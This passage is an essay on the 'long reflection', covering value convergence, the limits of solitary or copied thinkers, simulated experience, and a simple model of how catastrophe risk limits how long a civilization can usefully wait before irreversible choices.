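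In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that everyone would come to share the same values, whether or not there are moral facts. Moral facts might be too strange to motivate people, and without them, people with different starting values have little reason to converge. They put more hope in partial agreement, in which groups trade so that each gets what matters most to it, though threats and extortion could destroy the gains.

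*thinking (ever better) will continue* questions whether reflection could ever be complete, because how one should think is an infinite problem. Even if reflection never ended, its returns could still diminish steeply. There could always be more to learn, with each discovery improving the thinker's decisions half as much as the last.

### What a solitary thinker lacks

We can't know whether Aristotle would have rejected slavery after a thousand years of thinking alone. Besides arguments, the people who eventually ended it had testimony from those who had been enslaved, such as Olaudah Equiano's autobiography of 1789, and they faced revolts such as the one in Haiti. Chalmers notes that where philosophers have converged on questions such as human equality, the convergence may only reflect a change in society as a whole.

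Yudkowsky recognized the problem. He didn't want an AI to predict what people would become if they made their decisions "alone in a padded cell", so his proposal includes their influence on one another. Copies of one mind could supply some disagreement, but only if they differed enough. If *N* minds make errors of the same typical size, and any two minds' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their judgments multiplies the typical error by

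√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

Ten billion copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 still have 71% of one mind's error, while ten minds with a correlation of 0.1 have only 44%. A few people with very different lives may therefore correct mistakes better than billions of near-copies.

Having many thinkers may also help less in philosophy than in science. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes how philosophers divide big questions into small technical ones, as if they could rely on each other's findings, yet many doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical question on an expert's word. If each thinker has to work through the whole argument personally, ten billion people can't divide the work well, and one mind with centuries to think has an advantage.

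Simulated experience could supply some of what is missing. Carlsmith imagines a ghost that can visit any time and place, meet anyone, make copies of itself and try out new kinds of mind while other copies watch for signs of trouble. But a simulation is only as reliable as its assumptions. Aristotle thought that natural slaves lacked the ability to deliberate. If he had built that belief into a simulation, the results would have confirmed it.

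A simulation detailed enough to prove him wrong might contain minds that could suffer, which would make the experiment a moral problem. Carlsmith avoids this problem by stipulating that the ghost's activities have no moral significance.

The conditions in which people reflect may also affect their conclusions. A reader of *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that people often become dedicated altruists in response to urgent suffering. A society that had already dealt with its worst problems might produce fewer such people and therefore reach different conclusions.

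### What waiting costs a civilization

The rule that a prize growing at 30% a year justifies only about three years of thought is a poor guide here, because no civilization could keep growing that fast for thousands of years. A bigger drawback of such long reflection may be the risk of disaster in the meantime. As *What is existential security* points out, even a very low annual risk makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough period.

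Suppose a civilization has to make one irreversible choice. It has a 40% chance of choosing well now and would have a 60% chance after reflection. If the annual risk of catastrophe while it waits is *h*, and the risk would end once it acted, waiting *T* years is worthwhile only if

0.6(1 − *h*)*ᵀ* > 0.4

which means that *T* must be less than about ln(1.5)/*h*.

| Annual risk while waiting | Longest worthwhile wait |
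|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 405 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40,500 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 4 million years |

The risk people face while they reflect is a reason not to wait only if acting would reduce it, for example by spreading people across several star systems. Fast minds could fit 10,000 subjective years of reflection into one calendar year, but they would see only one year of real consequences.

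The model also assumes that a civilization can simply wait. Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, argues that ordinary small changes add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much stronger control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks that control would amount to a world government. People might also grow used to a static society and never want to end it, especially if a small group could veto any proposal to move on.

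Ord hoped that a bare minimum of binding international rules would make humanity safe. Even if they did, they wouldn't stop the gradual changes that Hanson has in mind. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* raises the related difficulty that making humanity safe may itself require some of the irreversible decisions that the reflection was meant to inform.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, adds that a future run by careful, altruistic philosophers would already have avoided most bad outcomes. The greater danger is that events pass a point of no return before such people are in charge, which a plan to reflect later does little to prevent.

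A more modest approach would delay only the decisions that are hardest to reverse, while people continued to trade, experiment and learn from the results. *Why viatopia is important* describes MacAskill's later idea of delaying major decisions in stages, for example by extending a global constitutional convention whenever delegates find more they need to consider. This resembles the stopping rule, since the delegates would continue only while more thought seemed worth the delay. But the delegates would make that judgment themselves, and after a lifetime of deliberation they might always find a reason for another extension.
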